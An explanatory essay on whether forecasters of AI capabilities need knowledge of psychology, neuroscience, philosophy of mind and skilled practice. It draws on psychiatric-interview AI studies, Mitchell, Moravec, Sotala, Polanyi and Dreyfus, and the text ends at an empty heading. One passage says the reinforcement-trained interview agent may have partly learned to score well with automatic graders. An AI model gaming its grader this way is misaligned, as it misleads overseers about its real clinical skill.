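# Whether people who predict AI capabilities need to understand human minds

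## What AI forecasts claim and what knowledge of minds could add

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. They disagree about what a forecaster has to know. Some think that claims about machine competence go wrong without knowledge of psychology, neuroscience and philosophy of mind, and familiarity with skilled work. Others answer that a system can reach a given level on a task, and an outsider can predict that it will, without anyone understanding how people do the same task. The two sides are often discussing different forecasts, and they mean different things by "knowledge of minds" and "need".

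### Five claims about one machine

Take an AI system that conducts a first psychiatric interview, the conversation in which a clinician gathers a new patient's history, looks for signs of danger and forms a first idea of the diagnosis. A forecaster could predict any of five things about it:

1. It passes a written test on interviewing.
2. It interviews well in a clinic.
3. It copes with unfamiliar patients.
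4. It replaces clinicians.
5. It understands the patient.

Language models already do well on written tests, which supply the evidence to be judged. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a model with no special training rated symptoms from finished interview transcripts about as consistently as human raters do. Its performance depended partly on the interviewer's questions. It did worse on free-form conversations than on guided interviews, and it tended to score symptoms too low when the patient had not reported them.

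Asking the questions is a separate skill. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 101 interviews with adult volunteers. One group talked to a model equipped with a notepad, expert-written guidance and diagnostic references, and the other talked to the same model with plain instructions. Two psychologists, who didn't know which version had been used, judged whether each transcript supported any diagnostic hypothesis. The equipped system's judgments matched theirs in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the plain one. With about fifty people in each group, this gap could be due to chance.

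*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) came closer to clinical practice. The team, led from Google DeepMind, had a language model practise on simulated patients, scored each conversation with an automatic grader, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour that scored well. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in text chats with the trained agent and with the base model it started from, and 15 other psychiatrists scored the transcripts blind. They gave the trained agent the higher score in 46 of 60 matched pairs. Its mean score for clinical skill was 3.04 on a five-point scale where 3 means satisfactory, compared with 2.32 for the base model. But the study didn't compare the agent with a clinician, and no real patient took part, so it is good evidence that the training helped but much weaker evidence that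 the agent interviews well in a clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) did take place in a working clinic, but that was in primary care, where physical examination and laboratory tests can fill gaps in the conversation.

Patients unlike those in a system's training pose a problem that forecasters call *out of distribution*. When Schmidgall and colleagues replaced the psychiatrist-actors with the patient simulator used in training, and kept the same automatic grader, the trained agent's score rose by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the base model's rose by 0.10. Simulated patients were easier for both, but the agent gained more from the kind used in its training. In a further test, the team wrote 256 simulated patients to provoke mistakes. The agent failed to escalate an acute danger in 33 cases, most notably where the patient hid a crisis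 behind ordinary physical complaints. Real patients vary in more ways than these. According to *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers still know too little about how the accuracy of psychiatric screening by language models differs by sex, age and race.

A forecast that AI will replace psychiatrists is a claim about an occupation. Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry*, broke the job into ten tasks and asked 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries whether future technology could fully take over each one, at least as well as the average psychiatrist. Of these, 54% thought it could reach a diagnosis from the available information, 42% thought it could take a history by interview, and 17% thought it could provide empathetic care. Only 3.8% expected their job to become obsolete. Alsalman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental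 Health Care*, put the same ten tasks to 100 physicians in Saudi Arabia in late 2025, 34 of them psychiatrists, and 24% thought AI was likely to take over empathetic care. The samples are too different to show a trend, and both surveys record opinions. Even a system that could do all ten tasks would not replace anyone until law, cost and patients allowed it. Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Psychiatry*, surveyed 121 outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina and report that patients still see a future for human psychiatrists.

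"It understands the patient" can mean that the system responds aptly to whatever the patient brings up, which a wide enough range of interviews could test. It can also mean that the system has a mind that grasps what the words are about. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980) concerns this second meaning. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that neither the man nor a computer running the same rules understands Chinese. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine the argument as one of their cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and point out that Searle set no limit on what such a machine could do. A forecaster who shares his view could expect the machine to succeed at every clinical task and still deny that it understands anyone.

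### Performance and competence

A forecaster who infers one of the wider claims from a score has to decide what the score reveals. For this purpose, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. *Competence* is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. *Performance* is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge.

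A system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their toys, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they may understand gravity but lack the hand control to keep hold of a toy. Machines also have limitations that affect their answers. Some image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and labels from the same list, people chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict.

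A system can also pass a test by using a shortcut. Many image networks recognise animals by texture, which works on ordinary photographs because an animal's skin normally matches its shape. Given a picture of a cat with elephant skin, they classify it as an elephant. This failure was shallower than it looked, because such a network relied on shape after researchers retrained it on pictures in which texture was useless.

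Some machine failures remain even after every allowance is made for the machine's handicaps. Firestone describes nine image networks that stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people need six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone is asking whether machines resemble human minds, not what they will be able to do. But the reason a machine fails or succeeds also matters to a forecaster, because a handicap may disappear as soon as an engineer removes it, while a score that rests on a shortcut is likely to fall sharply on new cases.

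Both possibilities arise with the psychiatric agent. The base model ended its interviews after a median of 8 turns, compared with 60 for the trained agent. Although training included no new medical texts, the share of interviews with a well-judged list of possible diagnoses rose from 33.3% to 68.3%. The base model probably already had much of the medical knowledge but stopped asking questions before it could use it. Anyone who took its low score as a lack of knowledge would have underrated it. The shortcut is harder to rule out. An automatic grader supplied the reward in training, and on the 60 pairs an automatic grader favoured the trained agent 55 times, while the psychiatrists favoured it 46 times. The agent may have partly learned how to get high scores from such graders.

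Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. The agent trained by Schmidgall and colleagues left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of its simulated interviews, but they did not test psychiatrists with the same checklist, so their study gives no human rate for comparison.

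### Four kinds of knowledge

*Psychology* studies behaviour and the mental processes behind it, such as memory, attention and reasoning. One branch studies tests, including their *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A psychologist looking at the interview agent would want to know whether machines that score high on the exam also interview well, regardless of whether people who score high do.

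*Neuroscience* studies the nervous system, including how cells signal, what different brain regions do, and how much processing the brain performs. This seems unlikely to help predict whether an interview agent will miss a suicidal patient next year. It is more likely to help with long-range forecasts, because some forecasters use the brain's computing capacity to estimate how large a machine could match it.

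*Philosophy of mind* is the study of what thinking, meaning, understanding and consciousness are, and whether anything other than a living brain could have them. A forecaster needs some of it to say what would make the claim "it understands the patient" true.

*Domain knowledge* is knowledge of a particular line of work. In psychiatry, it includes what a first interview is for, which omissions are dangerous, and what patients tend to hide. Part of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. *Intuition, empathy, and intellectual humility in psychotherapy* quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this point: "we can know more than we can tell". For example, in the 1940s the Dutch psychiatrist Henricus Rümke remarked that diagnosticians can rarely say exactly how they arrive at a diagnosis of schizophrenia. *Discrimination between schizophrenia and other psychotic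 conditions by clinician’s difficulty in attunement* recounts that he described a "praecox feeling", an immediate sense of the illness that arises during the encounter. *Diagnosing intuition* notes that this feeling can come from posture and facial expression before the patient has spoken, but that its validity is now in doubt. If the feeling does carry information, a text-only interview loses that information, and a forecaster who has never met such a patient might not think to ask about the loss.

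Knowing a job well does not guarantee that someone will forecast it well. Doraiswamy and colleagues offered two explanations for the scepticism of the 791 psychiatrists they surveyed. The doctors might be sensibly wary of hype, or they might overvalue their own skills and underestimate the pace of the technology. In Alsalman's survey, physicians who already used AI tools thought replacement more likely than those who did not, which is consistent with either explanation.

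### How forecasters reach their predictions

Where this knowledge enters a forecast depends on the forecasting method. Armstrong and colleagues sort the methods behind AI predictions into six categories. The last column below applies their scheme to the question of whether forecasters need to understand human minds.

| Method | How it yields a prediction | Where knowledge of minds can enter |
|---|---|---|
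| Causal model | Sets out what produces the outcome, so that different facts would give a different result | Among the causes, if they include how people or brains do the task |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without explaining what drives it | In the choice of what to measure |
| Outside view | Groups the case with others and expects the same course | In deciding which cases are alike |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons about what is impossible, or what problems someone must solve first | Throughout, when the argument is about minds |
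| Expert judgement | Relies on a specialist to bridge gaps in the argument | Through the specialist's training, if it covers minds |
| Non-expert judgement | Relies on an outsider, who may be an expert in something else | Through whatever the outsider knows |

Forecasters mix these methods, and a prediction that looks like pure trend can depend on a claim about minds. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and who gets the date from Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The expert relies on judgement alone for the premise that this much power is enough, and a neuroscientist might have evidence for or against it. Similarly, a forecaster who extends a curve of interview scores still has to judge which score would mean "safe with real patients".

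Extending a trend also works better for some kinds of progress than for others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *grind*, where more work and resources reliably bring the goal closer, from *insight*, where someone has to have a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, so extending the curve may be enough if a better interviewer needs only more simulated practice. But if it needs a new idea, the curve could flatten without warning, and the case for asking someone who studies minds is stronger.

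Part of the dispute is over who counts as an expert. Armstrong and colleagues class the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, as experts. They class Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked the field's claims in 1965, as an intelligent outsider, with no background in AI and, in their judgement, no specific expertise in theories of mind. Yet they rate his criticisms as more prescient than the Dartmouth proposal. Dreyfus worked in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and a reader who considers that knowledge of minds would call him an expert. Armstrong and colleagues call for objective criteria to decide which field is relevant when specialists from different fields disagree, and the debate over whether forecasters need to understand minds is about what those criteria should be.

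### What "need" can mean

In its strongest sense, "need" means that no good forecast of AI capabilities is possible without knowledge of human minds. One solid record of accurate forecasts from people or methods that lack this knowledge would refute that claim.

A more modest reading is that knowledge of human minds improves forecasts. Testing this requires comparing predictions made with and without that knowledge on the same questions, and the result may depend on what is being predicted. Psychology might help predict which patients the system will fail on, even if it doesn't help predict next year's exam score.

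On a third reading, the forecaster need not understand minds, but someone on the team or some part of the method must supply that knowledge. The psychiatric study shows how easily a forecaster could rely on such knowledge without noticing. Fifty-four psychiatrists reviewed the 127 simulated cases in its main automatic test, and two expert panels agreed on the 21 safety risks and 18 relational skills behind its hostile tests. A forecaster who knew nothing of psychiatry could plot successive models' scores on those cases and extend the line. The forecast might be good, but it would still depend on what the psychiatrists knew. The need for that knowledge is real but easy to meet here, because the test already contains it. It becomes harder to meet when the test leaves out something that matters in the clinic, because the curve would not show the gap.

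## The case that forecasters must understand intelligence

Melanie Mitchell states this position most clearly in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how people and machines form concepts and draw analogies. She starts with two recent forecasts about self-driving cars, both of which failed. In 2016 *Business Insider* expected 10 million on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within a year.

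Mitchell sees this as the latest case of overconfidence about AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Such optimism attracted funding, but progress stalled and funders withdrew. The field calls these slumps "AI winters", and they occurred in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

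Salesmanship explains some of this, but Mitchell thinks that sincere experts go wrong too, because they misjudge what intelligence involves. Her argument comes down to four steps:

1. To say how far away a goal is, a forecaster needs some idea of what reaching it takes. For human-level AI, that means an idea of what intelligence is.
2. The usual idea is wrong in ways that critics of AI have known about for decades.
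3. These mistakes make the remaining distance look shorter than it is.
4. Forecasts built on them therefore come out too early, and forecasters need a better understanding of intelligence to correct them.

The first step holds for only some forecasts. Someone who predicts that AI will match people by 2040 must have a view about what matching people requires, but someone who extends a curve of test scores to next year doesn't need one, at least until they explain what the scores mean.

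### Taking narrow success for a first step

When a machine does something impressive, people tend to assume that the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. Commentators called Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the first step of a revolution. IBM called Watson, its quiz-playing system, a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, was received similarly. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose early attack on AI Armstrong and colleagues rated highly, called this the *first-step fallacy*, borrowing the phrase from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that all AI work lies on a single path to general intelligence, so any improvement in any program counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing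 on the moon.

The monkey gets steadily higher, but it can't climb beyond the top of the tree. A forecaster can likewise measure real progress and still be wrong about where it leads. Dreyfus and Mitchell argue that this kind of progress can't reach common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of the world and the ability to use it in situations nobody prepared for. Mitchell's historical example is the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules written by human specialists. They broke down in new situations because the specialists had relied on knowledge that wasn't in the rules.

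Nobody can call a system a false first step without knowing where that line of work leads. Deep Blue fits the description well because it was built to search chess positions and could do nothing else. But GPT-3's direct descendants write programs, summarise documents and interview patients, so a person who called GPT-3 a step in 2020 was closer to the truth than one who classed it with Deep Blue. Whether this line of work will lead to general intelligence is still disputed, but a forecaster could have seen a difference between the two systems at the time, because GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without anyone rebuilding it.

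### Judging difficulty by human effort

Tasks that people find hard, such as chess, have mostly been easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as walking down a crowded street. People expect the opposite because they judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for them. This pattern is called *Moravec's paradox*, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was far easier to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

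Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Seeing and moving have evolved for roughly a billion years, and they use large parts of the human brain. Deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition that works only because these older systems support it. People don't notice how much the older systems do because they run without conscious effort. On this account, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much processing it needs.

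Mitchell finds the mistake in two predictions made decades apart. Simon held that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. This left perception out of the problem. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought, either now or in the near future. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underrated what happens in that second.

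Mitchell also objects to Google DeepMind's researchers describing Go as one of the most challenging of domains when their program AlphaGo mastered it, because that description reflects what people find challenging. The psychologist Gary Marcus offered charades as a contrast. Families play it without training, but it requires acting, language and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that these abilities were far beyond any AI.

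### Names that promise too much

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called *wishful mnemonics*. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and is likely to fool himself before anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

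Mitchell finds the same habit in how companies describe their products. An IBM executive, for example, said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Her more important examples for forecasting are the names of tests. By 2021 the best systems had passed the human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But each test covered only a narrow version of the skill in its name, the human scores typically came from people hired online, and systems could use shortcuts of the kind Firestone describes on many of the tests. A forecaster could therefore plot those scores accurately and still be wrong to label the plot "reading comprehension".

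It would help to word claims about AI understanding more carefully. *Machine understanding* (2026), a paper that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and recommends that anyone who makes such a claim specify the system, the target and the relation. "It understands the patient" would become something like "this model, with these instructions, can tell which of a patient's complaints point to danger". A forecaster can use the second claim because it could be shown to be false.

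Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She thinks human thinking also depends on the body and the emotions.

### Psychology can also bring the forecast closer

Mitchell uses the study of minds to argue that human-level AI is further away than it looks, while Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses it to argue that AI could go well beyond human ability once it nears it.

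Sotala draws on research into how people become experts. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, experts seldom weigh up options. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, which gives them a sense of what matters, what will happen next and what to do. In one of Klein's examples, a fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for such a fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed into a basement fire that he hadn't known about. Sotala interprets this as the lieutenant automatically comparing the scene with a store of mental representations, which people build up through practice with feedback.

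If that is what expertise consists of, we can ask what limits it in people. Klein found that their mental simulations handle about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that the limit comes from *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Computer models already handle thousands of variables. Small improvements in modelling may also make predictions much better. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were at 100 days, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors. Human learning speed is also limited, partly by accidents of biology such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes. Sotala sees no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at exactly those limits. He concludes that AI could substantially improve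 on human intelligence, and that a fairly quick rise to significant abilities in the real world "cannot be ruled out".

This argument is about what is possible and gives no date. Sotala also assumes that machine expertise will depend at least partly on models that work like human mental representations, because nobody has offered a serious alternative account of expertise. That is a reason to start with this assumption, but it isn't strong evidence that machine expertise will work the same way.

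Forecasters can still directly use his review's point that practice produces skill only where feedback is quick and clear. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well experienced people perform in them, with weather forecasters and chess masters among the good performers and psychiatrists and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Sotala adds that the AI of his day could truly master almost no fields except those with objective standards of success. So a forecaster might rank tasks by the quality of their feedback, whereas Moravec would rank them by evolutionary age. The psychiatric interview agent described earlier is consistent with this. Psychiatry gives slow and unclear feedback, so Schmidgall and colleagues had to create feedback with simulated patients and an automatic grader before the agent could learn from practice.

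Mitchell's and Sotala's arguments are compatible, because human-level AI could be slow to arrive and then improve quickly. But they draw on neighbouring parts of the same science, and Mitchell's makes AI look further off while Sotala's makes it look more formidable, so forecasters who are told to study psychology still don't know which way to move their estimates.

### Mitchell's list, five years later

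Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out to be much harder to develop than people expected. These examples, along with charades and theory of mind, can be compared with what has happened since.

Machines have improved most at **open conversation**, which Mitchell counted among their hardest challenges. The agent trained by Schmidgall and colleagues can now conduct a whole psychiatric interview to a roughly satisfactory standard. It has done so only in text chats with people acting as patients, and a companion that someone talks to for years would have to do more. Still, a machine that can hold a long conversation on a difficult subject is no longer far off.

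Driverless cars exist, but in far smaller numbers than promised. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Its fleet numbered in the low thousands and operated only in areas the company had prepared for. As Mitchell said, the forecasts of millions of cars by 2020 were badly wrong. But it would also have been wrong to conclude from their failure that the technology was decades away.

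Household robots have progressed least. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot and planned to have human operators control it remotely for chores it had not learned. 1X therefore hasn't yet automated housework, although the product shows that the company expects to.

**Theory of mind and charades** are harder to judge. An interviewer has to work out what a patient is leaving unsaid, and the psychiatric agent could do some of this. But it missed some of the dangers that simulated patients were hiding, and there are no human scores on the same cases to show whether people would do better. A text interview also doesn't test the ability to read gestures or act them out, as charades requires.

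AI managed conversation before housework, which fits Moravec's explanation better than Mitchell's list. Mitchell put conversation among the hard things because people do it without much thought. Moravec's test is how long ago a skill evolved, and language is much younger than sight and movement, so on his account conversation should have come first. The two tests are easy to confuse because they usually give the same answer, but in this case they differed and evolutionary age was the better guide.

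A simpler explanation requires no psychology. Models could learn from the vast amount of writing on the internet, but no comparable data existed for loading a dishwasher. A forecaster who considered only the available training data could have predicted that AI would learn to use language before it learned to load a dishwasher, even without knowing Moravec's work.

### What Mitchell has kept and what she has changed

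Mitchell's later work has shifted from how distant AI is to how anyone would know what it can do. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) set out the arguments on both sides and called for an extended science of intelligence that could help clarify them. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) returned to Minsky's failed forecast of 1967 and asked how close machines had now come.

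Her fullest recent statement is *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She still holds that success on a test named after an ability is poor evidence of the ability, and says that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. Her reasons include that test questions leak into training data, that models can use shortcuts, and that exams designed for people assume a human way of solving them. As in 2021, she recommends learning from the people who study minds, but she now mainly wants their experimental methods, because psychologists who work with babies and animals can't ask their subjects what they are thinking and have had to invent controls.

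Her view of the machines has shifted more. She now calls language models fluent in passing, and the abstract of the lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, grants that AI systems have exceeded human performance on many benchmarks meant to test humanlike abilities, but adds that they still struggle, in unhumanlike ways, with real-world tasks that call for the same abilities. The Science News article *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reports her view that these models do not "(yet)" really understand the world.

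The change is clearest in abstract reasoning. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that machines would need the *core knowledge* that infants have of objects, space and other agents, and that no one knew how to capture it. François Chollet had built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, around this kind of knowledge. Mitchell recounts that no entry in a 2024 competition reached the target of 84%, and that soon afterwards OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on one set of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

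Mitchell's group then asked o3 and two similar models to state the rule behind their answers on a simpler version of the puzzles. When the models got the answer right, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. So a good part of the models' success came from unintended rules, which supports her suspicion of scores. But 70% is also high for a type of system that, by her earlier account, often could not learn abstract concepts at all. She has judged the limits of scores more reliably than she has predicted how soon they would rise.

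Her one prediction about the field was that its cycle of springs and winters would probably continue. No winter had come by October 2026. That doesn't refute her, because she set no date, but a forecast without a date is of little use for deciding what to expect next year.

### Would knowing more about minds correct the error?

A theory of forecasting error should account for errors in both directions. Mitchell's fallacies mostly explain optimism, but forecasters have also been too pessimistic, including expert panels that underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Moravec's paradox is the one partial exception. If human effort is a bad measure of difficulty, a forecaster who relies on it will expect machines to do housework too soon but may also expect them to do advanced mathematics too late. Mitchell notes that complex mathematical problems have been relatively easy for machines, but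 she uses the paradox only to explain why AI is harder than people think.

Her evidence has the same slant. She collected predictions that had failed and some that had not yet come due. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Nobody could have called that a mistake in 2021, and whether it is one today depends on what "human level" means. A list of failures shows that overconfidence is common among people who make bold claims, but not how often forecasters in general are overconfident, because nobody was listing the predictions that AI would take longer than it did.

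Diagnosing an error also doesn't show that training in cognitive science would prevent it. Herbert Simon helped found both cognitive psychology and AI, and spent years studying how people solve problems. Few people in 1960 knew more about human thinking, yet he made the most extravagant forecast in Mitchell's history. She could answer that Simon had the wrong theory, since he treated thought as the manipulation of symbols and paid little attention to perception. That is fair, but forecasters would then need the correct theory of intelligence, which Mitchell herself says the field doesn't have. She compares present-day AI research to alchemy. If nobody understands intelligence well, forecasters have a good reason to widen their estimates in both directions, but much less reason to shift them to later dates.

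A direct test would compare forecasts from people with and without this training on the same questions, but Mitchell reports no such comparison. In a footnote, she answers a related objection that machines may not need humanlike cognition at all. She replies that machines working with people in a human world will need the same basic knowledge of that world that human thinking rests on. For example, a home robot has to predict that a toddler will run back for a dropped toy, and an AI interviewer that a frightened patient will say everything is fine.

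This reply gives forecasters a reason to study people even if machines work quite differently, because people largely determine what the job requires. Someone who knows what patients hide can say which cases a test of the interview agent should include. But the robotaxis suggest that how long engineers will need to handle those cases may depend little on a theory of how the mind or common sense works. Robotaxis share the road with pedestrians and impatient drivers, and their makers achieved this while psychologists were still arguing about how people do it.

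## The case from tacit knowledge and practical skill

People who drive well can't explain how they do it. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) quotes Michael Polanyi's remark that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace the skill of a driver. Some critics of AI forecasts argue that forecasters go wrong because they lack this kind of skill in the work they make predictions about, and that a course in psychology would not make up for it.

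### Skill that its owner can't put into words

Polanyi's clearest example is the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi showed that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he applied the same idea to perception, noting that we can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say which features we went by. He argued that people rely on the details while attending to the whole. Attending to the details can spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about their fingers.

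The cyclist can't state the rule for staying balanced, but Polanyi could, and an engineer could build it into a machine that balances. So calling a skill tacit describes people's access to their own skill and leaves open whether a machine could have it.

Hubert Dreyfus made the argument about machines in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He discussed a chess player who had thought aloud while choosing a move. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then began to work through possible moves. Chess programs of the time could also work through moves, but Dreyfus thought the player's skill lay in first seeing what mattered on the board.

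*What Computers Can't Do* (1972) generalised the argument. AI researchers assumed that someone could write rules to produce any orderly behaviour. Dreyfus replied that a rule doesn't settle when and how to apply it. "Keep a safe distance from the car in front" means one thing on a wet motorway and another in a traffic jam, so a driver who worked purely by rules would need a second rule to identify the situation, and that rule would raise the same problem. According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they are always already in a situation that matters to them, rather than starting from bare facts. They have bodies with needs and habits, and they grew up among people who taught them, mostly by example, how things are done.

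This familiarity helps readers understand "The box was in the pen", a sentence Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used in 1960 to argue against fully automatic translation. They take the pen to be a playpen because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need an encyclopaedia of such facts. Dreyfus doubted that even this would be enough, because the program would also need a sense of which facts were relevant.

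### From skill to forecasts

Dreyfus was arguing about what computers can do, but his argument can be extended to the people who forecast it. Someone who has never done a job learns about it from what people have said and written, such as textbooks, job descriptions and exams. These sources contain only the part of the job that people can describe. When a machine can do that part, the outsider thinks little is left and forecasts that it will soon do the whole job. Someone who does the job knows from experience that the textbook leaves a lot out, and expects the rest to take longer.

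Supporters of this argument tend to overlook that if practitioners can't describe the part of their skill that textbooks leave out, they also can't say how hard it would be for a machine to learn. They can point to places where the textbook fails, which is useful to anyone designing a test. But they think the missing part is large because it took them a lot of practice to learn, and Moravec's paradox implies that human effort is a poor guide to how hard something is for a machine.

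The argument also depends on the assumption that a skill is hard to automate if it is hard to state. That is reasonable only if engineers have to state a skill before they can give it to a machine, as they mostly had to in the first few decades of AI.

### The expert systems of the 1980s

Expert systems tested this idea. Their builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed specialists and turned the answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Some of the systems performed well. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In an evaluation published in 1979, eight specialists judged the treatments that MYCIN and a group of doctors had chosen for ten cases of meningitis. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But the cases were presented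 as written summaries, so someone had already examined each patient and decided what to record.

The hard part was getting the rules out of the specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called it the bottleneck. A specialist would state a rule, the program would apply it to a new case and get a silly answer, and the specialist would then add an exception that had seemed too obvious to mention. Each exception became another rule. As the rules multiplied, the systems became expensive to maintain, and they still broke down on unfamiliar cases in the way Mitchell describes.

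In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules, while experts have stopped doing so and respond to each situation as they have learned to see it. When an engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert can therefore only go back to the kind a beginner uses. The Dreyfuses expected expert systems built from such rules to be competent at best.

MYCIN's scores suggest that this ceiling was too low for some well-documented problems, but it held up well as a forecast about the whole approach. They learned something from understanding skill that they would not have learned by counting the rules in each new system. The industry shrank partly because of the bottleneck and partly because the special computers that many systems ran on lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines. The failure showed that asking experts for rules was a poor way to give their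 skill to a machine, but it left open whether there was a better way.

### Which jobs computers could take

Economists turned the same idea into a theory of employment. A conventional program needs someone to specify every step, so computers took over work whose steps people could write down, including much bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production. Many of these jobs paid middling wages. Employment grew instead in well-paid work that relies on judgement and in badly paid work that relies on adapting to people and places, such as cleaning and care. Autor used the name *Polanyi's paradox* for the difficulty of automating work whose steps people can't write down. In 2014 he thought the challenges of replacing workers in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". He also thought commentators overstated how far machines replace people because they ignored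 how often machines make people's work more valuable.

A forecaster can use this theory without any account of how the mind works, because it only requires asking whether anyone could write out the steps of a task. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked that question in *The New Division of Labor* (2004), and chose driving as a hard case. A driver who turns left across oncoming traffic has to judge the speed of the approaching cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what the other drivers intend. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce this behaviour.

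The evidence at the time supported their view. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entry covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140. But five vehicles finished a similar race the next year. In 2010 Google revealed that its experimental cars had been driving on public roads, with a person ready to take over, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

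Levy and Murnane understood driving well, and they were probably right that nobody would write out the rules for a left turn, but they were wrong about machines. Engineers combined detailed maps and laser sensors with software that learned to recognise cars and pedestrians from examples, so they never needed a complete set of rules. The book has been a better guide to jobs, since people still do nearly all paid driving twenty-two years after it was published.

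### Machines that learn from examples

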